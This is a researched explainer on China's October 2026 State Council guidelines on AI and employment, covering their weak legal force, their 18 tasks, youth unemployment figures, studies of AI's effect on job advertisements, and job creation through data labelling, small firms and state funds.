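# China's October 2026 guidelines on artificial intelligence and employment

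## What did the State Council's office issue, and how binding is it?

China's October 2026 guidelines on artificial intelligence and employment are a policy document from the General Office of the State Council, which issues papers to provinces and ministries on behalf of China's cabinet. They aim to create more jobs from the spread of AI and to slow displacement, meaning the loss of a job, or of most of its tasks, to AI. The full title translates as *Opinion of the General Office of the State Council on Adapting to the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Helping to Build an Employment-Friendly Development Model*, and the document number is Guobanfa [2026] No. 29. The General Office dated the guidelines 16 October 2026 and published them on 23 October.

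The guidelines loosely bind officials but do not bind employers. A company that introduces AI without warning its staff does not breach them, though it may well breach China's labour law, which is older and much more binding.

The full Chinese text is in 凤凰网's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), a reprint on the Phoenix news portal. The stated aim is "inclusive development", in which technical progress and industrial upgrading go together with more jobs and better livelihoods. The General Office uses the verb 减缓, to slow or ease, for displacement and does not promise to prevent job losses. The guidelines come amid fast AI adoption. According to the official English summary, Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion) in 2025, and by the end of that year more than 30% of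 manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI.

The guidelines contain 18 tasks in six areas:

| Area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Job creation | 1. Open up AI employment in emerging fields<br>2. Help small firms keep and add jobs<br>3. Develop new forms of AI employment and entrepreneurship<br>4. Develop new AI occupations |
| Employment-friendly upgrading | 5. Tap AI's job potential in traditional sectors<br>6. Slow displacement<br>7. Establish an employment-risk assessment |
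| Skills | 8. Train innovative AI talent<br>9. Run special AI training programmes |
| Employment services | 10. Use AI to deliver employment policy<br>11. Make job services more intelligent<br>12. Give more support to people changing jobs |
| Rights and social protection | 13. Adapt workers' rights to work alongside machines<br>14. Improve social security for flexible and platform workers<br>15. Adapt income distribution to AI |
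| Monitoring and response | 16. Monitor risks and give early warning<br>17. Research AI's effects on employment<br>18. Prepare responses to employment risks |

Most press coverage was about tasks 6 and 7, which take up two paragraphs. The rest of the document is largely about growing the AI industry, training people for it and improving public services.

### Where an "opinion" stands in Chinese law

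The National People's Congress and its standing committee pass China's laws. The State Council's administrative regulations rank below laws, followed by local regulations from provincial congresses and rules from ministries and provincial governments. An opinion (意见) of the General Office ranks below all of these, in a category Chinese lawyers call administrative normative documents. The legal commentator Zhang Ying puts the guidelines in this category in 虎嗅网's *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026), and finds that they create no new legal duty, do not define a "large" shock to employment, and set no penalty.

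The guidelines contain no penalties, and the General Office could not have created any through an opinion. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal rules can do that. The absence of penalties is therefore less significant than it looks, although the State Council did choose a kind of document that cannot impose fines.

The opening line addresses the guidelines to the governments of the provinces, autonomous regions and centrally run municipalities, and to the ministries and agencies under the State Council, but not to firms. The guidelines carry weight with these officials because the preamble includes the phrase "with the State Council's consent" (经国务院同意), which puts the cabinet's authority behind the text. A governor who ignored them would not break any statute but would be disregarding an instruction from above. Zhang Ying expects the guidelines to serve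 mainly as internal guidance for officials and to direct where policy money goes, with some influence on how judges weigh cases.

Documents of this kind usually take effect through the plans and notices that provinces and ministries issue to carry them out. Provincial plans tend to set the numbers, deadlines and responsible bureaus. Ministries issue notices on their own part of the work and occasionally a formal rule. For example, an earlier State Council policy set a national target of more than 90% adoption for new AI devices and agents by 2030. In July 2026, Chongqing's municipal government wrote the same figure into its own five-year plan, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), along with a local goal of a core AI industry worth over 250 billion yuan.

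The General Office made the human resources authorities and the development and reform authorities responsible for coordinating the October guidelines at every level of government. Nationally, these are the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency. Each region and department is to carry out the guidelines "in light of actual conditions". The guidelines don't name a ministry for any of the 18 tasks, although many State Council documents put one in brackets after each item. This will make it hard to tell who is responsible if a task isn't carried out. Zhang Ying nonetheless predicts that ministry guidance and local rules will make the assessment of job effects a practical compliance step within one or two years, which is only one commentator's forecast but fits the usual pattern.

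### What the verbs commit anyone to

With sanctions out of reach, the differences in force lie in the verbs.

The General Office's instruction to "establish" (建立) an employment-risk assessment for AI applications is about as firm as the guidelines get. It covers application-scenario projects, which put AI to use in a particular setting such as a factory line or a hospital. Where such a project falls in a field with controls on market entry and could cause a large shock to employment, officials are to assess the job risk while they review the project, and the guidelines do not soften this to "encourage". For projects in all other fields, officials are to do the assessment "in light of actual conditions", which leaves them free to do very little. The Beijing News (新京报) points out in *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026) that the General Office gave no list of industries and no threshold for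 a large shock, and that the clause should not be read as a new approval step for every AI project.

The instruction to "prudently manage" (稳慎把握) covers the scope, intensity and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries, and its aim is to reduce the shock to workers "as far as possible". The Chinese sentence has no subject, but the guidelines are addressed to governments, so it most naturally means that officials should take care over what they promote, subsidise or approve. The clause sets no limit on how fast AI is adopted and no test of whether an official has been prudent.

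The guidelines use the word "encourage" (鼓励) eleven times, in nine of the 18 tasks. For instance, the General Office encourages local governments to add AI specialities to the system of professional titles, through which Chinese engineers and other professionals gain formal rank. A province can decline to do this without violating the guidelines.

The guidelines use "explore" (探索) to invite officials to experiment, and an experiment that fails or stays small still counts as exploring. Task 10, for example, asks officials to explore an automated system that would identify which employment policies a person qualifies for and send them the details.

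In the best-known sentence of the guidelines, the General Office *encourages* firms to *explore establishing* an unemployment buffer period when AI is introduced on a large scale, with advance notice to affected workers and help changing jobs. "Encourages" and "explore" soften "establishing", so the sentence does not require firms to create a buffer period.

The phrase "according to regulations" (按规定) can make a promise sound weaker than it is, because the rules it refers to are enforceable. The guidelines' firmest promises to workers are the ones that were already in force. Under task 12, for example, agencies are to pay unemployment insurance in full and on time, according to regulations, to people who have lost their jobs and have the right cover. The Social Insurance Law already provides that entitlement, and the General Office neither raised it nor extended it to anyone else.

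All the provisions on companies follow the same split. For anything companies are not already required to do, the guidelines use the verbs "encourage", "guide" or "support". The one stronger verb, 督促 (roughly "supervise and press"), appears in task 13 and applies to pay, rest and workplace safety, which are existing legal duties.

### No numbers and no new money

The guidelines set no numerical targets, such as jobs to create, workers to retrain or projects to assess, and no deadlines, even for setting up the assessment mechanism. They also have no dedicated budget. The General Office points instead to existing funds: special loans for firms that keep or add jobs, the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, and the unemployment insurance scheme. The new research centres on AI and employment are also to draw on the existing resources of universities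 and institutes. Most of the named funding therefore reaches companies, as credit or investment. The guidelines name no funding for the unemployment buffer period, so a firm that tries one will presumably pay for it unless a province does.

English-language reports have often made the guidelines sound stronger than they are. EconoTimes' *China Tells Firms to Pair AI Adoption With Support for Affected Workers* (2026) reports that companies "are asked to set limits" on how broadly and quickly they introduce AI, but the Chinese clause names no companies. The article also presents advance notice as a request to firms and the buffer period as an encouragement, although a single "encourage" governs both in the Chinese text.

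Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* on the business news site Caixin Global, wrote that the authorities were "urging" companies to give notice and support, which is close to the original. The AI-generated digest on the same page overstates the guidelines by using "requiring" for both the assessments and the companies' notice. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* kept the word "encouraged".

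Xinhua's official English summary omits both the buffer period and the advance notice, as does its Chinese one, 新华社's *国务院办公厅印发《关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见》* (2026), so readers who want to know what employers face have to read the original sentence.

### From AI Plus to the October guidelines

The guidelines came fourteen months after the State Council launched the AI Plus initiative in August 2025, a programme to bring AI into almost every industry and much of daily life. The initiative aimed for adoption of new AI devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Employment was a minor part of it. Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* notes that the State Council called for more training in AI skills and stronger assessment of employment risks.

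At a news conference on 27 January 2026, the human resources ministry promised a document on AI's impact on the job market, along with other employment support (Li, 2026, *New policies seek to boost employment*). The document appeared almost nine months later, issued by the cabinet's office instead of the ministry. The change of issuer matters because a ministry cannot give orders to other ministries of equal rank, and most of the powers over AI projects belong to other agencies.

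In between, the government issued two broader employment policies. An action plan on stabilising and expanding employment came out in May, and the State Council's plan for an "employment-first" strategy over 2026–2030 followed in June. Huang described the June plan in *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* as the latest in a flurry of job-market interventions. Zou (2026) reported in *China to streamline its employment structure* that it covers the whole labour market, from fairer hiring to better matching of people and jobs, with the use of AI to support entrepreneurship as one part.

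The June plan is in some ways weightier than the October guidelines. The State Council issued it in its own name, as Guofa [2026] No. 16, while the guidelines belong to the General Office's Guobanfa series. The plan also includes a numerical goal, which Zhang Ying cites as 10 million subsidised training places a year. Zhang Ying also cites a programme to create jobs through AI, another to help workers change jobs, and assessment of how major policies and projects affect employment. The plan also requires monitoring of how AI creates and destroys jobs. Zhang Ying reads the October guidelines as setting out in detail how the plan applies to AI, which seems right.

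The "unemployment buffer period" was new in October, at least nationally. The Economic Daily's *AI时代如何平衡创新和就业* (2026) called it the term's first appearance in a national policy document. In September, Jiangsu, a manufacturing province on the east coast, had already said it would explore a buffer period in labour-intensive industries, together with a minimum share of human participation in the work.

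The assessment was only partly new. Since 2024, central policy had called for officials to weigh job creation and unemployment risk when deciding on major policies and projects, according to 新京报. In October the General Office applied that general duty to AI projects and tied it to the project review. Zhang Ying's claim that AI's shock to employment had never before been treated at the State Council's level as something to consider before deployment is slightly overstated, given the 2025 AI Plus text. Still, a whole document on the subject, addressed to every province and ministry, was a real change.

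The guidelines did not cancel the AI adoption targets. Provincial officials now have both a 90% target with a deadline and an instruction to be prudent, which has no figure or deadline. An inspector would probably check the target first.

### Since publication

Follow-up was modest in the first six weeks. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official responsible for high technology, told a news conference that the government would strengthen monitoring and early warning of job displacement and adapt social insurance to new ways of working. Wang also promised detailed AI Plus plans for key industries and a guide classifying application scenarios, according to *密切关注人工智能对就业影响，发改委明确应对举措* (祝, 2026). The guide could eventually help officials decide which projects need an assessment, but Wang announced no new rules for employers. On 22 November Jiangsu signed a five-year employment plan, *江苏省“十五五”促进高质量充分就业规划*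 (江苏省人民政府办公厅, 2026), which appeared in the press on 5 December. The plan includes employment-impact assessment and an early-warning system for unemployment, but its preamble cites the June national plan and the province's own development outline as its basis, not the October guidelines. *安居乐业共美好* (刘, 凌 and 何, 2026), a late-November article in the magazine Banyuetan, reports that Jiangsu was exploring a buffer period in labour-intensive industries, but this continues the September measures and is not a result of the guidelines. Other provinces may have acted too, since local documents can take weeks to become public after signing, as Jiangsu's did.

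## Is AI making it harder for young people in China to find work?

AI is probably making it harder for young people in China to find work, but it explains only a small part of youth unemployment so far. The rate was already very high before language models came into wide use, and it has barely changed since. Chinese data show employers advertising fewer junior jobs in the kinds of work that AI can do. Nobody has measured how many young people are unemployed as a result.

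### The official figures

In October 2026, 17.2% of the urban labour force aged 16–24 was unemployed, compared with 7.3% at ages 25–29 and 3.9% at ages 30–59, according to National Bureau of Statistics figures in TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). The rate for all ages was 5.1%. The ten-month average was 5.2%, the same as a year earlier and within the government's target of about 5.5%, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026).

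These unemployment rates come from the bureau's monthly household survey, which counts people as unemployed if they have no work, are looking for it and could start soon. Anyone who did at least an hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed. The youth rate is the unemployed share of young people who are working or looking for work, and it excludes students, as EconoTimes' *China's Youth Joblessness Stands at 18% as Some in Dali Seek Work* (2026) notes. Because most people of that age are students, far fewer than one in six of all young people are unemployed.

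The bureau's youth unemployment rate used to include students who were looking for work. It reached 21.3% in June 2023, the highest ever recorded, and the bureau stopped publishing it that August. The bureau resumed publication in January 2024 without the students, arguing that their main task is to study. The first new figure, for December 2023, was 14.9%. The two series aren't comparable, so the fall from 21.3% to 14.9% is very weak evidence that young people's prospects improved.

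Since then the rate has jumped each July and August, when graduates start looking for work, and fallen over the winter. The August peak was 18.8% in 2024 and 18.9% in 2025. The rate reached 18.9% again in August 2026 and fell to 18.0% in September, according to Now Finance's *9月城鎮16至24歲失業率降至18%* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*, called the August 2026 figure a record, but it only equalled the 2025 peak, and it is a record only in the series that excludes students.

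Because of the seasonal swing, the fair comparison is between the same month of different years:

| Surveyed urban unemployment rate | October 2024 | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 16–24, excluding students | 17.1% | 17.3% | 17.2% |
| Ages 25–29, excluding students | 6.8% | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| All ages | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

The youth rate is stuck at a high level. It is not climbing, although AI spread through Chinese offices during exactly these two years.

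### Causes that do not depend on AI

Generative AI did not push youth unemployment to its June 2023 record, which came before Chinese companies could offer their own chatbots to the general public. Under the old method, the rate had already reached 19.9% in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

One cause is the growing number of graduates. The Ministry of Education expected 12.7 million people to graduate from Chinese universities and colleges in 2026, which is 480,000 more than in 2025 and about 40% more than in 2021. The government's target for 2026 was just over 12 million new urban jobs. Some graduates go on to further study, and others fill places left by people who retire, so the gap is smaller than these figures suggest. Still, China needs several million more entry-level jobs a year than it did before the pandemic.

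Demand for young workers has been weak. Wu (2026), in *China's youth unemployment rate edges down in May as economic strains persist*, wrote that foreign wars and geopolitical strife had made it harder for young people to find work. Firms have also had existing staff work longer hours, which is far easier than hiring a graduate when orders are uncertain. Employees worked an average of 48.3 hours a week in September, according to Now Finance.

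The property slump took away a large source of jobs for graduates. Developers started about 63% less floor space in 2024 than in 2021, according to the statistics bureau. That meant less work for architects, civil engineers and sales staff, and for the banks and local governments that had relied on mortgages and land for income. The government's 2021 curbs on private tutoring removed another common first job.

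There is also a mismatch between what students learn and what employers want. Zhang and Li (2025), in *How is AI reshaping the employment market*, described a worsening fit between workers' education and their jobs across the job market. Universities are slow to correct this. ShanghaiTech University's *AI时代的中国劳动力市场* (2026), a study of online job advertisements, compared the popularity of 240 undergraduate subjects with changes in hiring and found a correlation of only 0.23. Applicants respond to the job market at the time they apply, but it has changed by the time they graduate four years later.

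Zhang and Li found that jobs and applicants became better matched in the occupations most exposed to AI. The underlying research covers about 1.62 million matches between jobs and applicants from January 2021 to July 2025. It attributes the improvement to employers in these occupations, who began to state their requirements more clearly and to raise them. A better match can therefore mean that weaker candidates no longer get these jobs.

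All these causes hurt young people most, because a firm under pressure stops hiring before it starts firing. An ordinary hiring freeze would produce the gap between 17.2% unemployment at ages 16–24 and 3.9% at ages 30–59, so the gap can't be used as evidence that AI is affecting jobs.

### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Much of the alarm about AI and jobs comes from estimates of exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or assist with. Exposure leads to displacement only if a firm adopts the technology, reorganises the work around it and then decides that it needs fewer people, and a firm may not take all of these steps.

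Researchers usually estimate exposure to AI by splitting an occupation into tasks and asking experts or a language model which of them AI could handle. Zhang Dandan and colleagues did this for China using about 1.25 million job advertisements posted on the recruitment site Zhaopin between 2018 and May 2024. They matched the duties in each advertisement to a list of 2,087 work activities and had an AI tool score each activity. Their results differed slightly from American ones, since a "sales" job may involve different work in the two countries.

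*人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* (Li Lixing and Wang Anqi, 2026), a Peking University review of the research, warns that exposure scores tend to overstate AI's effect because they measure what is technically possible. Adoption is much lower. The review cites adoption rates of about 20% among firms in the national economic census and 25.5% among small and micro businesses in a Peking University survey in early 2026. A study that used job advertisements to detect adoption found that about 25% of listed Chinese companies had adopted generative AI by the end of 2025. Surveys of individuals give higher numbers. In one by Zhaopin, 78.2% of 3,112 workers said they used AI at work every week, although that sample does not represent the workforce.

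The best-known Chinese figure of this kind is an 87% "replacement rate" for junior programmers. *AI时代稳就业要做好两个“加法”* (Yuan Zhenshan, 2026), a Science and Technology Daily commentary on the October guidelines, attributes it to a Tsinghua University report, along with rates of 92% for legal document assistants and 85% for basic market analysts. The source appears to be a skills report launched at Tsinghua in June. Caixin Global covered the launch in *AI Reshapes Corporate Structures and Hollows Out Management, Report Says* (2026). The commentary does not explain how the rates were calculated.

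The 87% "replacement rate" for junior programmers most naturally refers to the share of their work that AI could do. It cannot be the share who have lost their jobs, since measuring that would require headcounts before and after, and a way to separate the effect of AI from other changes. The remaining 13% may be the work that an employer most needs a person for, such as working out what the customer wants or taking responsibility when the system goes down.

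The ShanghaiTech data show that the two can differ widely. Java developers, a large group of programmers, have an exposure score of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, one of the highest among common occupations. Employers posted 188,635 advertisements for them in the first four months of 2026. Their share of all advertisements had fallen by 0.24 percentage points, or about a third. That decline is serious but far smaller than 87%, and it covers only new advertisements, not people who lost their jobs. Advertised pay for Java developers rose by 14.8%, as one would expect if the advertisements that disappeared were for junior posts.

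### What 743 million job advertisements show

The ShanghaiTech study is the largest attempt so far to measure changes in hiring in China. The team collected about 743 million records from five recruitment platforms, covering 2022 to April 2026, and removed duplicate texts to leave 116 million distinct job descriptions. They used a language model to extract the requirements and duties from a sample of 2.3 million, then built a list of 65,200 standard items from the results. GPT-5.5 scored each item for exposure and twelve other qualities, and pattern-matching software applied the scores to the full set. The pattern matching had a correlation of 0.947 with human coding.

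The team also scored "human complementarity", meaning how far a job depends on judgement, presence and responsibility. A highly exposed job might gain from AI if its complementarity is high, but AI is more likely to replace the worker if it is low. Of about 40 million job advertisements in January–April 2026, 33.2% were for highly exposed work, and 26.6% were for work with both high exposure and low complementarity.

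That 26.6% is a rough figure, because the study classifies some jobs inconsistently. Its summary uses Java developers as an example of workers AI helps, but the table in the full report lists them among those under pressure of replacement. The full report's text describes telephone sales as the typical job under pressure, but its table lists telephone sales among the jobs AI helps.

Across 1,043 occupations, those with higher AI exposure scores in late 2023 tended to have larger declines in their share of job advertisements by early 2026. The correlation was −0.47, the most negative of the thirteen qualities measured, and exposure was associated with about a fifth of the variation between occupations. Jobs that need manual skill or on-site presence grew.

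To estimate how many advertisements were missing because of AI, the ShanghaiTech team measured changes from September–December 2023, using the least exposed on-site occupations as a comparison group. If advertisements for exposed work fell more than those in the comparison group, the team counted the difference as a shortfall.

| ShanghaiTech estimate | 2024 | 2025 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
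| Shortfall in the period | 2.6% | 30.1% | 16.9% |
| Cumulative shortfall | 1.0% | 10.1% | 15.1% |
| Cumulative missing advertisements | 0.94 million | 9.05 million | about 13.59 million |

The team thinks firms did little in 2024, cut too deeply in 2025 and then rehired some people after learning what AI could actually do. The cumulative figure kept rising because the partial recovery in 2026 did not make up for the job advertisements already lost.

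These estimates depend on the comparison group, because they assume that without AI, demand for accountants and copywriters would have moved in line with demand for nurses and drivers. That is hard to believe for these years, when the property slump hit office work and food delivery boomed. Meal couriers' share of job advertisements rose by 1.61 percentage points, one of the largest changes in ShanghaiTech University's table of common occupations. The largest fall in the table, 1.67 points, was for general factory workers, whose exposure to AI is low. Clearly, much besides language models was affecting demand. The seasons also differ, since the starting point is an autumn and the latest figures cover a winter and spring.

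The full report calls its evidence descriptive and warns against reading correlation as cause. Its preferred interpretation is that the shortfall reflects a shift in demand related to AI. It also notes that online platforms cover white-collar jobs in big cities better than manual jobs or jobs in small towns.

A missing advertisement does not equal one missing job, and there is no reliable way to convert 13.59 million advertisements into a number of people. The database holds more than six records for every distinct job description, which suggests that many advertisements are reposts. But one advertisement can also cover several openings. Mo Yiqing and colleagues found about 300 million openings in 73 million advertisements on the site 51job.

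The study is most useful on the question of young people because it estimated how steeply hiring fell as exposure to AI rose, separately for each level of experience, pay and education. The slope was −0.25 for jobs asking for one to three years' experience, against −0.05 for those asking for five to ten. By pay, it was steepest at 5,000–8,000 yuan a month (−0.31) and turned positive above 12,000 yuan, meaning that employers sought more people for highly exposed senior jobs. This pattern is harder to attribute to the property slump, which should have hurt senior staff too, although cautious employers might prefer experienced people in any downturn.

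A degree seems to give some protection. Hiring fell more steeply for jobs open to people with a junior-college education or less (−0.23) than for jobs asking for a bachelor's degree (−0.16) or a postgraduate one (−0.11). Most advertisements still nominally accept people with little experience (92.2% in the median occupation), but employers are asking newcomers for a wider range of skills.

### What other Chinese studies add

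Older research suggests instead that AI added jobs. Li and Wang cite a study by Hu Lianyi and colleagues, which used job advertisements and patents to estimate that AI created about 1.14 million net new posts on a recruitment platform between 2016 and 2021, or 2.6% of the growth in posts. AI helped existing workers and created new tasks faster than it replaced old ones.

Li and Wang contrast this with foreign studies, in which generative AI is associated with less junior hiring. In American payroll data, for instance, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 13% relative to other workers. The difference is probably due more to timing than to country. The Chinese estimate ends in 2021, before language models could write a usable report or a working program. The ShanghaiTech figures, which begin after ChatGPT's release, are much closer to the foreign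 ones. Hu and colleagues found that even in the earlier period, AI raised demand for experienced people in particular.

Two further studies in the review concern the quality of work. In one, Liu Hang and colleagues found that when a firm's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, the share of flexible workers in its demand for labour was 1.13 percentage points higher. Firms were using AI together with cheaper flexible staff to replace some full-time employees with little education or experience. The effect is modest, but it falls on the kind of job many people start out in.

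Zhang Yi and Jiang Shan studied more than five million advertisements for part-time work from July 2022 to June 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, daily pay for the work most exposed to it, such as translation, writing and programming, fell by about 19.9% on average, apparently because demand fell. That is a surprisingly large effect for seven months in which ChatGPT was not officially available in China, so it needs confirmation over a longer period.

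Advertisements for AI jobs aimed at new graduates rose by 47.3% in a year, according to Securities Times' *报告：新发校招AI岗位同比大增47.3% 硬科技企业求职热度攀升*. But there were few of these jobs to begin with, and the ShanghaiTech team found that hiring for algorithm specialists as a whole had shrunk, because the decline in older specialities such as recommendation systems outweighed the growth in work on language models and robots.

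Firm-level evidence on young workers is missing. Chinese studies of individual companies have found that AI reduces demand for routine, low-skilled work and may increase total hiring, but most of them cover technology from before ChatGPT. The key question is whether Chinese firms that adopt generative AI hire fewer interns, new graduates and junior office staff, and Li and Wang list it as open.

### How a junior job disappears without a dismissal

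Suppose an accounting firm has twelve junior staff who check invoices, draft routine reports and prepare files for the senior accountants. Each year four of them leave or are promoted, and the firm replaces them with four graduates. The firm then buys an AI system that does most of the drafting and checking. It dismisses nobody, but it now hires one graduate a year instead of four. After two years it has six juniors instead of twelve.

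In this example, six graduates never saw a job advertisement that would have existed a few years earlier. They may well have found other work, and none of them could know that AI was the reason the job wasn't advertised. Because nobody lost a job, there is no severance to pay, no case for a labour court and no layoff for the press to report.

When a job exposed to AI is cut, AI does part of the work and the firm spreads the rest among the people who remain. The ShanghaiTech team found that 56% of the most exposed quarter of occupations shrank faster than the pool of tasks they consist of, compared with 33% of ordinary occupations. The tasks had moved into other jobs. Yicai's *AI助力劳动市场* (2026), a news report on the study, gives the team's estimate that about 21 million posts, or 18.6% of the total, arose from this regrouping. These posts tend to suit someone who can handle a piece of work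 from start to finish, which a new graduate usually can't.

Accountants learn the trade by doing junior work, so if the firm in the example trains three fewer graduates a year, it will have fewer senior accountants to promote later. But each firm can hope to hire experienced staff from its rivals, so none has much reason to pay for the training. The ShanghaiTech team calls the result an "entry trap", in which employers want experience but no longer provide the jobs where people used to get it.

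The squeeze may not be permanent. *当AI越来越聪明* (Yang Yanqing, Chen Haowen and Jiang Rui, 2026) presents an economic model in which basic AI competes with beginners, while more capable AI can give them expert advice and so raise what they can earn. This result is theoretical and depends on firms still having a reason to hire beginners.

Official statistics capture only part of this. They count graduates who keep looking for work as unemployed, but they leave out those who stay on for a master's degree to avoid the job market, and they count those who deliver meals as employed. AI could therefore do real harm to young people's careers without raising the unemployment rate much.

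The advance notice and unemployment buffer period in the October guidelines help people who already have an employer, so they do little for young graduates who haven't been hired. The parts of the guidelines on job creation and training matter more for this group.

### How much of youth unemployment is due to AI?

No Chinese study supports a percentage. The evidence does, however, put some limits on the answer.

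AI cannot explain why youth unemployment became so high, because the rise came first. It is also unlikely to explain much of the present rate. ShanghaiTech's estimate of the cumulative shortfall in job advertisements grew from 1% in 2024 to about 15% in early 2026, but the youth unemployment rate barely changed, from 17.1% in October 2024 to 17.2% in October 2026. If AI had added several points to the rate, something else must have offset that, and it is hard to see what, especially as the graduating class grew by almost a million over the same period.

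The strongest objection to relying on the unemployment rate is that young people may have gone into delivery work or back to university instead of becoming unemployed. AI may therefore have harmed the kind of work young people get more than their chance of finding any, but this supports the same conclusion about the rate itself.

Unemployment among people aged 25–29, which deserves more attention than it gets, rose from 6.8% to 7.3% in two years. People in their mid-twenties are the natural candidates for jobs that require one to three years' experience, where hiring fell most steeply as exposure to AI increased. The rise in unemployment is small and may have other causes, such as the growing number of people who finish a master's degree at about that age. Even if AI caused the whole rise, it would account for about one in fifteen of the unemployed in that age group.

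AI has probably made it harder to get a first or second office job in fields such as copywriting, translation, basic accounting and programming, but it has probably added only a little to overall youth unemployment. The second judgement is more likely to go out of date, because the ShanghaiTech data stop in April 2026 and firms have since had access to much more capable models.

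## How are the guidelines meant to create jobs?

The guidelines rely on the spread of AI to create jobs. Under tasks 1 to 5, officials help AI firms grow and help other firms use AI cheaply, and the General Office expects hiring to follow. This could well happen in services and in some small firms. It is much less likely in data labelling, which the guidelines pick out for poorer regions, because AI already does much of the routine work. The widely publicised new occupations are mostly official names for jobs that people already have.

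### AI firms in the east, data labelling inland

In task 1, the General Office encourages eastern provinces to develop core AI industries and steers central and western provinces towards related work, such as data labelling and making smart devices. AI developers in Shanghai or Hangzhou need training data and hardware, which places with lower wages and rents can supply, so growth in the coastal AI industry should create jobs inland.

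Data labelling means marking raw data so that an AI model can learn from it, such as by drawing a box round every pedestrian in a scan of a street. The National Data Administration is extending its labelling pilots from seven cities to 39, according to *我国将在32个城市部署第二批数据标注先行先试工作* (高, 2026).

The data-labelling industry is small. Jiangsu had 132 labelling firms with nearly 19,000 workers in September 2026, according to Xinhua Daily, the province's newspaper. Guizhou, a poor south-western province that has specialised in data for a decade, had 135 data collection and labelling firms with just over 16,000 workers, China Central Television reported. If all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China had as many labellers as Jiangsu, the total would be under 600,000, compared with 12.7 million new graduates in 2026. Some of the larger local figures measure something other than employment, such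 as the 25,000 people who, according to the Hunan news site Rednet, were trained in the city of Changsha.

Basic labellers earn 3,000–4,000 yuan a month, according to Xinhua Daily. One labeller in the city of Xuzhou earns from a few hundredths of a yuan to just over a tenth per box. At a tenth of a yuan, a labeller would have to complete 35,000 boxes to earn 3,500 yuan. People with specialist knowledge earn far more, and monthly pay across the industry ranges from 2,000 to 50,000 yuan.

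AI is now automating the basic labelling work. An image that once took five minutes to label takes about one, because a model draws the boxes and a person corrects them. The number of images would have to grow fivefold to keep the same people busy. Sun Chao, who runs a data firm in Xuzhou, told Xinhua Daily that automation can replace about 85% of the labour in mature fields such as driving and factory inspection. This is one manager's estimate, but it is consistent with what happened at another Xuzhou firm, which opened in 2025, grew to about 100 staff, then shrank to just over 20 full-time employees as orders dwindled.

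The National Data Administration encouraged this change in June 2026 by issuing a plan to move labelling from mainly human work to human–machine work with experts closely involved, Zhejiang Daily reported. The plan makes sense for data quality, but the doctors, lawyers and engineers who can do expert labelling mostly live in large cities, and the work easiest to move inland is the work AI is taking over. Shanghai's Xuhui district nevertheless plans to send basic image labelling to Yuanyang, a county in Yunnan, where local people would do it after a short course, according to *用工显著缺口！徐汇人工智能训练师相关岗位平均薪资提升近50%* (2026), a post by the city's human resources authorities (上海人力资源和社会保障). The Yuanyang jobs may not last long. Changsha, which has 59 universities and colleges, has a better chance of keeping skilled labelling work.

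The industry's main hope is training data for robots. Zhejiang Daily reports that a general-purpose robot model needs around ten million hours of high-quality data on real physical interaction, and that the world had about 500,000 hours at the start of 2026. Firms in Guizhou are already filming factory work and operating robots to record more. But if one person produces 1,000 usable hours a year, fewer than 10,000 people could close the gap in a year. Labelling, rejected recordings and rival firms collecting the same data could multiply the number of workers needed several times, and the industry would still be small by Chinese standards.

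Manufacturing smart devices could create more jobs than data labelling. Foxconn's iPhone plant in Zhengzhou, in central China, has employed around 200,000 people in busy seasons, about ten times Jiangsu's labelling workforce. However, the guidelines contain no estimate of jobs in device manufacturing, and newer factories tend to need fewer workers.

### Cheap AI for small firms

Small firms employ a lot of people but often lack the money and staff to adopt AI. Task 2 is meant to make AI cheap enough for them to use it to grow. The measures include a support programme for AI start-ups, open-source software, public help with going digital, and simple products that the General Office describes as "small, fast, light and precise" (小快轻准). Officials are also to guarantee (保障) small firms and sole traders equal use of data and algorithms under the law, but the guidelines don't specify who would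 hear a complaint if a platform denied a shop access to its data.

Cheap AI can also let a small firm operate with fewer people. If an online shop has five staff and AI takes over a fifth of their work, such as answering routine messages, four people can handle the same orders. The shop then needs 25% more orders to have enough work for all five, and even more before it hires a sixth. It might get those orders if AI helps it sell abroad or offer something new. But if its rivals buy the same tools and total demand stays weak, the shops can't all grow by 25%.

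There is little evidence on which of these outcomes is more common. In the Peking University survey that Li and Wang cite, about a quarter of small and micro businesses had adopted AI by early 2026, but that figure does not show whether they then hired. PwC's *2026全球人工智能就业晴雨表* (2026), based on more than a billion job advertisements on six continents, found that the firms with the largest productivity gains also raised pay and added staff. This is mildly encouraging, but successful firms tend to hire anyway, the finding isn't specific to small firms, and PwC sells advice on adopting AI.

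A Yicai editorial argues that jobs will also come from AI developers, who will need many small firms and workers to teach their systems about the physical world. That work is mostly data collection again, and the robot figures above suggest it won't employ very many people.

### State funds, loans and start-ups

Task 3 is meant to create jobs through new AI companies. Government funds invest in them, open-source projects lower the cost of starting one, and incubators provide practical help. The five-year employment plan of June 2026 had already called for more start-ups built on AI, as Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) notes.

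The General Office names two funds without giving their size. The government launched the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund in December 2025 with about 100 billion yuan of central government money, and hopes to bring the total to roughly a trillion yuan with money from local governments and private investors. The National AI Industry Investment Fund has about 60 billion yuan in capital.
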